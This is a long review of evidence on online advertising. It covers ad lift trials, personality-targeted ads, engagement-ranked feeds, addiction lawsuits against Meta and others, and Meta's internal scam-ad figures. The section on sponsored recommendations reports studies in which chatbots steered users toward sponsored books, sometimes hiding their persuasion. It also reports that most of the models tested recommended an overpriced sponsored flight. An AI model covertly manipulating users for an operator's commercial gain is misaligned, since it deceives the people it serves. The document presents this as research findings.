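| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If 105 people buy after seeing an ad with a true lift of 5%, the ad caused five of those purchases. An advertiser who estimated the lift at 24% would attribute about 20 of the 105 purchases to the ad, and one who estimated it at 64% would attribute about 41.

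Gordon and his co-authors blame the data more than the methods. Facebook's system shows ads to people who are likely to respond, and correcting for this would require records of each auction that platforms don't usually keep. An advertiser would probably do no better, because it knows much less about each user.

The trials also show that the typical effect on any one person is small. If 1% of people would buy without an ad, a 5% lift raises the figure to 1.05%, or one extra buyer for every 2,000 people. An advertiser who reaches a million people gains 500 sales, which may well pay for the campaign, but the ads do not control what people buy. However, some campaigns had much larger effects than the median, and the sample leaves out advertisers who never run trials.

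### Ads matched to personality

Matching an ad's wording to the viewer's personality might make it more effective. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three real campaigns. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had endorsed. In their database of people who had taken a personality test and shared their Likes, those who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

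For a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some ads for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences, all women, for a week.

| Audience | Ad written for | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | extraverts | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
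| Extraverts | introverts | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. Matching produced about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness, a liking for new ideas and experiences. In the low-openness audience, 0.96% of people installed the app after seeing the matching ad, compared with 0.41% after the mismatched one. Matching made no significant difference among people high in openness.

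In the third campaign, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to an audience already known to be introverted. An ad about winding down after a hard day brought in about 15% more installations per person reached than the company's usual ad, which promised intense action. The new ad may have been more appealing in general, though the researchers report further analysis suggesting that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

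It is debatable whether any of this was manipulation. The targeting was covert, since nobody told the women that their Likes had determined which ads they saw. But introversion isn't a weakness, and the researchers chose to start with consumer products because these are relatively uncontroversial. They warn that someone could use the same method to aim casino ads at people with traits linked to problem gambling, though they didn't test this.

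### When two ads reach different people

The researchers chose an audience for each ad, but Facebook controlled which members of that audience saw it. Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that this could have distorted the results.

Suppose half of an audience are keen shoppers, who buy 2% of the time after seeing either of two ads, and the rest buy 0.5% of the time. If the platform shows the first ad to a group that is 70% keen shoppers and the second to a group that is 50% keen shoppers, the purchase rates will be 1.55% and 1.25%. The first ad will appear 24% more persuasive, although the two are equally good.

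Researchers use paired-ad tests to measure how the two ads' audiences differ, but in a test of persuasion that difference confounds the comparison. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that persuasion tests combine the effect of an ad's content with the effect of the platform's choice of viewers, and that the experimenter can't see how the viewers differ.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. Most of them work for Meta, at least part-time. They examined two kinds of test that Meta offers to advertisers:

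- In a *lift test*, Meta randomly assigns people to a group that can see the ad or to a control group that can't. The auction runs in the same way for both groups. If the ad wins a slot for someone in the control group, Meta removes it at the last moment and shows the next-best ad.
- In an advertiser's *A/B test*, Meta compares two or more versions of a campaign. It randomly decides which version each person could see, but its delivery software then picks the viewers for each version separately.

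Burtch and colleagues compared the groups in each test by age, gender, type of phone, activity on Meta's apps, and the 72 numbers in an embedding that Meta uses to rank ads. They divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary, and treated any result above 0.2 as meaningful. In 3,204 lift tests, 0.16% of the differences were that large, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

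This supports the trials that Gordon and his co-authors analysed, which compared people who could see an ad with people who couldn't, but it weakens studies that compare one ad with another. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviews 133 published studies that used the platforms' tools and concludes that most are wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

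Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both ads identical settings, including the exact place where they appear. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when advertisers had done this, but only three tests in their sample met this condition, and a search covering two years found only 17 more.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that delivery software can threaten the validity of studies like theirs, but argue that it is very unlikely to explain their results. Their data rule out the simplest version of the objection, which is that Facebook merely found better customers for one of the beauty ads. That ad would then have sold more to both audiences, but each ad sold better to the audience it was written for.

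However, the software might also have been better at finding likely buyers when an ad suited its audience. Delivery appears to have been uneven in the crossword campaign, where one ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other 8,926. It is safest to read the 1.54 figure as combining the effects of wording and delivery. An advertiser benefits from both, but the figure doesn't show how much a matching message sways the person who reads it.

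### Cambridge Analytica and messages written by AI

Personality targeting became notorious because of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the firm's records and reported in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some of its staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The regulator found no significant involvement by the firm in the Brexit referendum. It didn't measure whether the firm's ads changed anyone's vote.

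Language models have since made it easy to write a separate message for each type of person. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI-written iPhone ads as more effective when the wording suited their level of extraversion or openness. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay $33 more for the iPhone in the ad written for extraverts. The equivalent difference for openness was $19, which could be due to chance.

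Political ads show a similar pattern. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four studies, each with between 440 and 804 British participants. Participants rated ten ads for persuasiveness, and gave higher ratings to those that suited their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that matched ads kept their advantage after people were warned about the targeting.

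A rating is weak evidence that a message changed someone's mind, though. The British studies cite a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find a message and their attitudes or intentions to justify using ratings, but this means one measure accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other.

Tailoring shows less benefit when studies compare tailored messages with good general ones. In a 2024 study, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed more than 8,000 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages changed people's views, but those tailored to the reader did no better overall than those that weren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of ads written by people and by language models. The AI-written ads did about as well as the human-written ones when they were tailored to personality, and better when they used general principles of persuasion.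 General persuasion techniques may therefore do more than tailoring to make AI-written messages effective.

### Sponsored recommendations from a chatbot

A chatbot can also respond to what a person says, answer objections and describe the alternatives. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models of early 2026. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

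Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
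| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised that share, by a similar amount for all five models. Even when the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion, the share was 14 percentage points higher than when it described the books neutrally.

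The chatbots rarely made up facts. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, praised it more warmly, and linked it to what the person had said they liked. They described the other books flatly or added caveats. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot had played down the alternatives. But the chatbots weren't randomly assigned these tactics, so this doesn't prove that playing down the alternatives caused people to choose the sponsored books.

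These effects are much larger than those in the Facebook trials, but the participants here had already decided to choose a book, the options were similar, and they paid nothing. Changing which book someone takes is easier than making them buy something they hadn't planned to. The results also show what a chatbot can do when its operator tells it to sell, which isn't how every company uses one. ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers, so the experiment's closest condition is the one with neutral descriptions.

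Some operators could go further and instruct models to favour sponsored products, and the models seem likely to comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 leading models, when their instructions mildly encouraged it, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In a follow-up with ten open models, the most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average, and with two OpenAI models it eliminated them. These tests involved no human buyers, and users who don't suspect a problem would have no reason to make such a request.

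### Whether labels help

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and "Sponsored" labels than without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the labels may have helped a little. The people who saw the labels took part about two weeks after those who didn't, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. More than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

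One explanation is that people can't tell from a label on a book that the chatbot's whole description is a sales pitch. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports this with a trial in which 1,500 participants discussed policy issues with a chatbot. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants were told that it was meant to persuade them, and about 79% of those told this remembered it. Another group saw only a label saying that they were talking to an AI, which added little because 98% of participants without the label already knew that. Disclosing the intent to persuade may affect policy opinions and book choices differently, so it would be worth testing the same wording on a shopping chatbot.

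People can also miss a disclosure. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, 49% noticed no ads in a chatbot's answers even though the answers carried a disclosure. Without a disclosure, people found answers containing ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. With a disclosure, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that discloses its ads clearly may therefore be trusted less than a competitor that does not.

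*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. The sample is very small, but the result contrasts with how rarely people in the experiments noticed the ads.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, by offering each participant $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

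This test shows that people wanted the book about as much as others wanted theirs, but not whether they would have preferred a different one. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real sponsor might pay to promote a product because it is overpriced or hard to sell.

### Whether buyers end up worse off

The advertising industry argues that restricting targeted ads would harm consumers, according to *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, a review of the economic evidence by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti. This is plausible, since a relevant ad can save someone a long search or tell them about a product they didn't know existed. But whether the advertised product is a good deal depends on what else they could have bought.

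Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, compared products from ads targeted at their participants with competing products from search results and products picked at random. Every participant assessed all three kinds. Identical products cost about 10% more on average in the ads than in the search results, and the sellers in the ads were more than twice as likely to have a poor rating. Digital Content Next (2023), a trade body for publishers, adds that participants were less familiar with the sellers in the ads.

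This is direct evidence that a targeted ad often isn't the best offer available. But the study compared offers, not purchases. Someone might see a lamp in an ad, search for it and buy it more cheaply elsewhere, in which case the ad left them better off. Search results are also a fair comparison only for people who would have searched.

The longest experiment on the subject, however, did not show that ads make Facebook much worse. For years, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, asked 53,083 people, some with ads and some without, how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a month. Some of the offers were real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. If ads made Facebook much worse, the people without them should have asked for more money, but the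 two groups' answers didn't differ significantly.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* compared Facebook users who saw ads with a randomly chosen group who saw none. It found no significant difference in how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. In a 2024 version of the paper, the typical user wanted about $32, and the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about $3. So either the ads bother people very little, or their benefits roughly cancel out the annoyance. More than half of the paper's authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

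A smaller experiment that didn't depend on Meta reached a similar result. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for some users and, for others, replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%. People shown the replacement ads clicked on far fewer ads and spent 13% less time on the site over several months. Neither change affected how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook.

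The replacement result is some of the best evidence that targeting gives users something they respond to. It counts against Alessandro Acquisti's remark, quoted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that there is little robust evidence that anyone except data intermediaries benefits from targeted ads. But Kleinberg and colleagues showed in theory that a person can spend longer on a feed without getting more out of it. The unchanged valuations also suggest the benefit to users was small.

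The studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues looked at whether advertised products are good value, while the Facebook experiments measured what the whole service is worth to people, including friends' photos and local groups. A buyer who doesn't know that an advertised lamp was cheaper elsewhere has no reason to value Facebook less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared ads with no ads, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of targeting.

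Both findings could easily be true. If one user in 20 overpays by $5 each month because of an ad, the average loss is 25 cents per user. That is far too small to show up in an experiment that can only detect differences of $3 or more, and the median user loses nothing. Across 3 billion users, the losses would still total $750 million a month.

### Harm to a small group

An average or a median can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a million people see betting ads for a month. For 995,000 of them, the ads are mildly useful or entertaining, worth $1 to each person. The other 5,000 have a gambling problem, and the ads lead each of them to lose an extra $200. The gains come to $995,000 and the losses to $1 million, so the average person is half a cent worse off, and the median person is $1 better off.

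None of the experiments above could reliably detect this. If one person in 200 had a gambling problem, there would be about 265 among the 53,083 Facebook users and about two in each group of 400 people choosing an ebook. Asking people how much money they would accept to give up Facebook might even give the wrong answer, because someone with a compulsion may demand a lot of money to give up whatever feeds it.

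Short trials miss harms that take time to develop. The beauty campaign ran for a week and the ebook task took about 11 minutes, while a taste for betting or a debt can build up over months. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated conversations with a shopping chatbot could make people more trusting or more sceptical.

Researchers could test whether gambling ads cause harm by withholding them, since aiming casino ads at people with a gambling problem would be unethical. For a year, a platform could show no gambling ads to a random half of the people who would otherwise see them, then compare how much money the two halves lost. It would have to report the results separately for people who had shown signs of a problem beforehand, and it would need participants' consent to link the results to bank records.

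Meta already has most of the tools needed to test whether ads leave buyers worse off, since its lift tests withhold one advertiser's ads from a control group. But those tests exist to help advertisers, and they measure the outcomes advertisers care about. A casino's lift test would count an extra deposit from someone with a gambling problem as a success.

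## What ranking for engagement does to users: field experiments and court cases

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok get most of their income from advertisers, but much of what people see on them is posts and videos that nobody paid the platform to show. The platforms rank these largely by predicted engagement.

### Why an ad business ranks unpaid posts

A feed's advertising income is the product of three numbers:

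Ad revenue = hours spent × ads per hour × average price per ad

Ranking unpaid posts mainly affects how many ads a user sees. Someone who spends 30 minutes a day on a feed that shows 40 ads an hour sees 20 ads. If better-chosen posts keep them there for three more minutes, they see 22. The platform also records more clicks and pauses during the longer visit. Ad models train on such records, so engagement can raise the price of an ad as well.

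The feed and the ad system have different objectives. Both use models to predict how someone will respond to a post or an ad, but only the ad system combines that prediction with a bid, in an auction. A video that holds a person for ten minutes can do very well in the feed even if it never leads to a purchase, while an ad for boiler repairs may interest almost nobody except people whose boilers have just broken.

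The systems that rank posts and ads may become harder to separate, because Meta plans eventually to use a single model for both. That model could still serve two objectives, since predicting a click is a separate step from deciding how much to value it. But to rank a friend's photo against an ad, Meta would need to score both on one scale, which means deciding how much revenue justifies moving the photo down. Meta hasn't explained how it would set that amount.

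### What happens when a platform shows more ads

A platform can also play more ads per hour, at the risk of driving people away. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this risk among almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service, over 21 months from June 2014.

Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine test groups or to a large control group that kept the usual arrangement. The test groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with one ad per break, two, or breaks alternating between one and two. People heard fewer ads than planned, partly because Pandora didn't always have a suitable ad to play and partly because the experiment changed only its mobile apps.

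| Group | Ads heard per hour | Listening in the final month (control = 100) | Total ads heard (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.74 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Usual number | 3.63 | 100 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.02 | 97.1 | 134 |

The last column multiplies the other two, so it is approximate. It treats all listening as ad-supported, although about 1% of users were paying for an ad-free version before the experiment.

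Each extra ad per hour reduced listening on Pandora by about 2.1%. One more ad per hour is 28% above Pandora's usual level, so it would play about 25% more ads in total despite the lost listening. Its ad revenue would rise unless the price per ad fell by about a fifth. More ads also led some listeners to buy the ad-free version for $4.99 a month.

The effect on listening kept growing for about a year, so a month-long experiment would have found an effect only a third as large. Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or giving it up, and only about 18% came from people listening less on the days they used it. A second Pandora trial, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took over a year to settle, but subscriptions settled in under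 six months.

The 2.1% figure may not carry over to Facebook, because audio ads interrupt the music, whereas people can scroll past an ad in a feed. In the Facebook experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding most ads lengthened visits by only 6%, which also suggests that people tolerate a lot of advertising. If a platform doesn't want to show more ads per hour, the obvious way to sell more ads is to make people stay longer.

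### How a feed scores a post

A typical engagement-based feed predicts several actions for each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

Feed score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Here p₁ might be the chance of a like and w₁ the points a like is worth. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

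The best-known weights are Facebook's. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, based on internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, that an early version of the ranking formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

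Take two invented posts and three of these actions:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a plain reshare | Chance of a substantial comment | Feed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.285 |
| Angry political post | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.440 |

The political post ranks first, although the person is five times as likely to like the photo. If a substantial comment were worth five points instead of 30, the photo would rank first, by 0.235 to 0.190. The predictions are the same in both cases, so more accurate predictions wouldn't settle which post should come first. Somebody has to decide how many points a comment is worth, and people comment on things that infuriate them as well as things they enjoy.

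According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. They wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that some political parties in Europe had told Facebook they were posting more attacks because of the change. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. It also said that people will find ways to exploit any formula.

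The documents are good evidence of the formula and of what staff feared, but weaker evidence of how much the change altered politics, since parties might have had other reasons to post more attacks. Facebook's later decisions suggest that the staff's fears had some basis. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that the company had cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero the year before, and that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content without becoming less active.

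### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and her co-authors designed their study to separate the effect of ranking from people's choices of whom to follow, since either could fill a feed with angry posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, and left out ads. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

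The results are in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.24 would mean that a randomly chosen tweet from Twitter's ranking scored higher than a randomly chosen recent one about 57% of the time, and a gap of 0.75 would mean about 70%.

| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with the latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
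| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet the participants only slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked its political choices less than the plain list of recent tweets. Kleinberg and colleagues described this kind of gap between what people do and what they want in theoretical work. The gap was clearest for politics. On other subjects, engagement seems to have been a tolerable guide to what people wanted.

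The researchers also tested a remedy, ranking tweets by what people say they want. They picked the ten tweets each person valued most from the roughly 20 that person had rated. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people may sincerely want a one-sided feed.

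When the researchers made a small change to the rule, breaking ties between equally valued tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and the list did not become more one-sided. A real platform chooses from far more than 20 posts, which might include polite tweets from the other side that this small pool lacked.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time, which is not how people normally read a feed. They also gave their view of the other side right after reading each tweet, so the change in that view may not have lasted.

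### Changing the feed for weeks

To find out whether such effects last, researchers have to change what people see and then wait. In one of the largest tests, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and, for three months, gave a randomly chosen group of them a feed that showed the newest posts first.

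People given the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms, which shows how much the usual ranking is worth to a company that sells ads. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, so a newest-first feed is not neutral or safe. The trial found no significant effect on political knowledge or, as Milli and colleagues note, on how people felt about the opposing party.

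Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in force for part of that period, so its usual ranking may have promoted less misinformation than it normally does. The trial also changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else's stayed the same. If ranking encourages politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, those posts also reach people with a newest-first feed, so comparing the two groups would miss even a large effect.

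Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find changes in attitudes. In one, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and three co-authors randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the ranked or newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from newest-first to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change, and neither switch significantly affected how people felt about the other party.

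The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and people tend to keep following the same accounts. This may help explain the result at Meta, where Guess and colleagues turned off ranking for people who had used it for years. If ranking's influence persists through the accounts people follow, three months without it might change little.

In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days in 2024, the extension moved those posts down the feed for some users and up for others. Seeing fewer of them warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The researchers left X's own ranking on throughout,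 so they did not measure how much that ranking adds to the effect.

Platforms may lose money by hiding toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and two co-authors hid such posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads, and their own posts became less toxic.

Effects on well-being seem small for the average adult. In a paper released in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some of about 35,000 people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. A comparison group stayed off for only the first week. A combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. On a bell curve, a gain of 0.06 would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. The experiment removed the whole app, including friends'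 posts, so it provides little evidence about the effect of ranking alone.

The experiments provide convincing evidence that ranking changes what people see and how long they stay. Changes in attitudes were small or absent, and differed between studies. These null results don't prove that ranking is harmless, since none of the feed trials ran for longer than three months, and the Pandora effect tripled after the first month. But political beliefs may not develop in the same way as listening habits, and nobody has shown that the missing effects would appear with more time.

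### Verdicts and settlements over addictive design

These feed experiments studied adults, but the main US court cases concern children. Plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, of trying to addict young people and so contributing to anxiety, depression and suicide. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict anyone.

Kaley's case was the first to reach a jury. The 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. After a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury decided in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.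 The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

The verdict is narrower than the headlines about it suggest. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, and the jury had to judge what happened to one woman, not estimate how the same apps affect a typical teenager, as a randomised experiment would.

Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, rather than on ranking, because Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Autoplay can prolong a visit whatever order the videos come in. An appeal court could therefore uphold the verdict without deciding whether ranking for engagement is harmful.

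The second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two teenagers, aged 16 and 18, who said they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms around 9. TikTok and YouTube settled with both. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second of them on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. Snap settled the following Monday, which ended the trial without a verdict, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

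Meta also settled with 51 states and territories, eight days after the states' federal trial against it began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if its main rivals adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum averages $1.21 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026).

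The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18. They include:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, falling to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms
- a block on use between midnight and 6 am, which also needs a parent's permission to lift
- no display of the number of likes
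- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

The time limit directly limits the first term in the revenue formula, because a teenager who has to stop after two hours sees no more ads that day. The feed option may have less effect, because under the settlement a teenager has to choose the newest-first feed, whereas the Meta trial of 2020 assigned people to it, and the ranked feed keeps people on the platform longer. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in Oakland, objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day, Newsday (2026) reports. Other critics doubt that a court could have imposed some of the terms without violating the constitutional right to free speech.

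Reports conflict on whether the deal is final. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* says the judge approved it on the day of the announcement for the 29 states in the federal case, but the Daily Journal later described it as awaiting her approval.

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and has won twice. In March 2026 a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for consumer-protection violations and child-safety failures, according to *First Social Media Addiction MDL Bellwether Trial Settlement*, a page by Seeger Weiss, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. In October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty because Facebook had misled people about its control of their personal data, in a case that grew out of Cambridge Analytica, according to Schuettler (2026), *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The second ruling is not a finding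 about engagement or addiction, and Meta says it will appeal.

More trials are due in 2027, including two in cases brought by the school districts of Tucson and Charleston. The states' settlement may produce a different kind of evidence, because it requires an independent auditor to assess how well Meta's new protections for teenagers work.

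## Scam and harmful ads: internal company records and panels of users

A platform that sells ads can earn money from advertisers who cheat its users. Much of the evidence for this comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters journalists obtained and reported on in November and December 2025. Employees in Meta's finance, legal, safety and engineering teams, among others, wrote the documents over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the Reuters articles, which won a Pulitzer Prize. Outside researchers have also studied the problem by asking volunteers to share the ads they see.

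### Meta's estimates and its replies

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that also covers illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. A narrower group, "higher risk" scam ads, showed clear signs of fraud. Staff estimated that people saw 15 billion of these a day and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them. That works out at four or five a day for each daily user, and about $1.28 in revenue per thousand impressions.

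| What Reuters reported from the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads. The true figure was lower, but Meta declined to give it. |
| People saw 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day | The documents present a "selective view". User reports of scam ads fell 58% in 18 months, and Meta removed over 134 million scam ads in 2025 up to early November. |
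| In early 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take action that cost more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. |
| Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to | This is not Meta's policy. |

Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta put fraud at less than 10% of revenue but gave no other figure. The share could be 9% or 1%, and each percentage point of Meta's 2025 revenue is $2 billion. Meta says it made the estimate to check its planned spending on safety. Staff planning such spending have a reason to count doubtful cases, so the estimate may well be too high. Meta could settle the matter by publishing the later figure and the method used.

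The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million in the first half of 2025. If the 10.1% estimate was right, the team could have removed only about $1 in every $67 of revenue from banned ads. It could have removed even less if it blocked honest advertisers by mistake, because their lost spending also counted towards the limit. But Meta also planned to cut the banned share from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, which is nearly 19 times the limit. Either the limit covered only part of Meta's enforcement or it was looser than it sounds, which gives Meta's reply some support. Still, the manager in charge took the limit seriously, writing to colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

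Staff also expected fines of up to $1 billion, while ads with a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Those two figures alone would give a company little financial reason to act quickly.

The fall in user reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that people had stopped reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The reports were about messages rather than ads, but someone who gets no answer after reporting a message may not report an ad.

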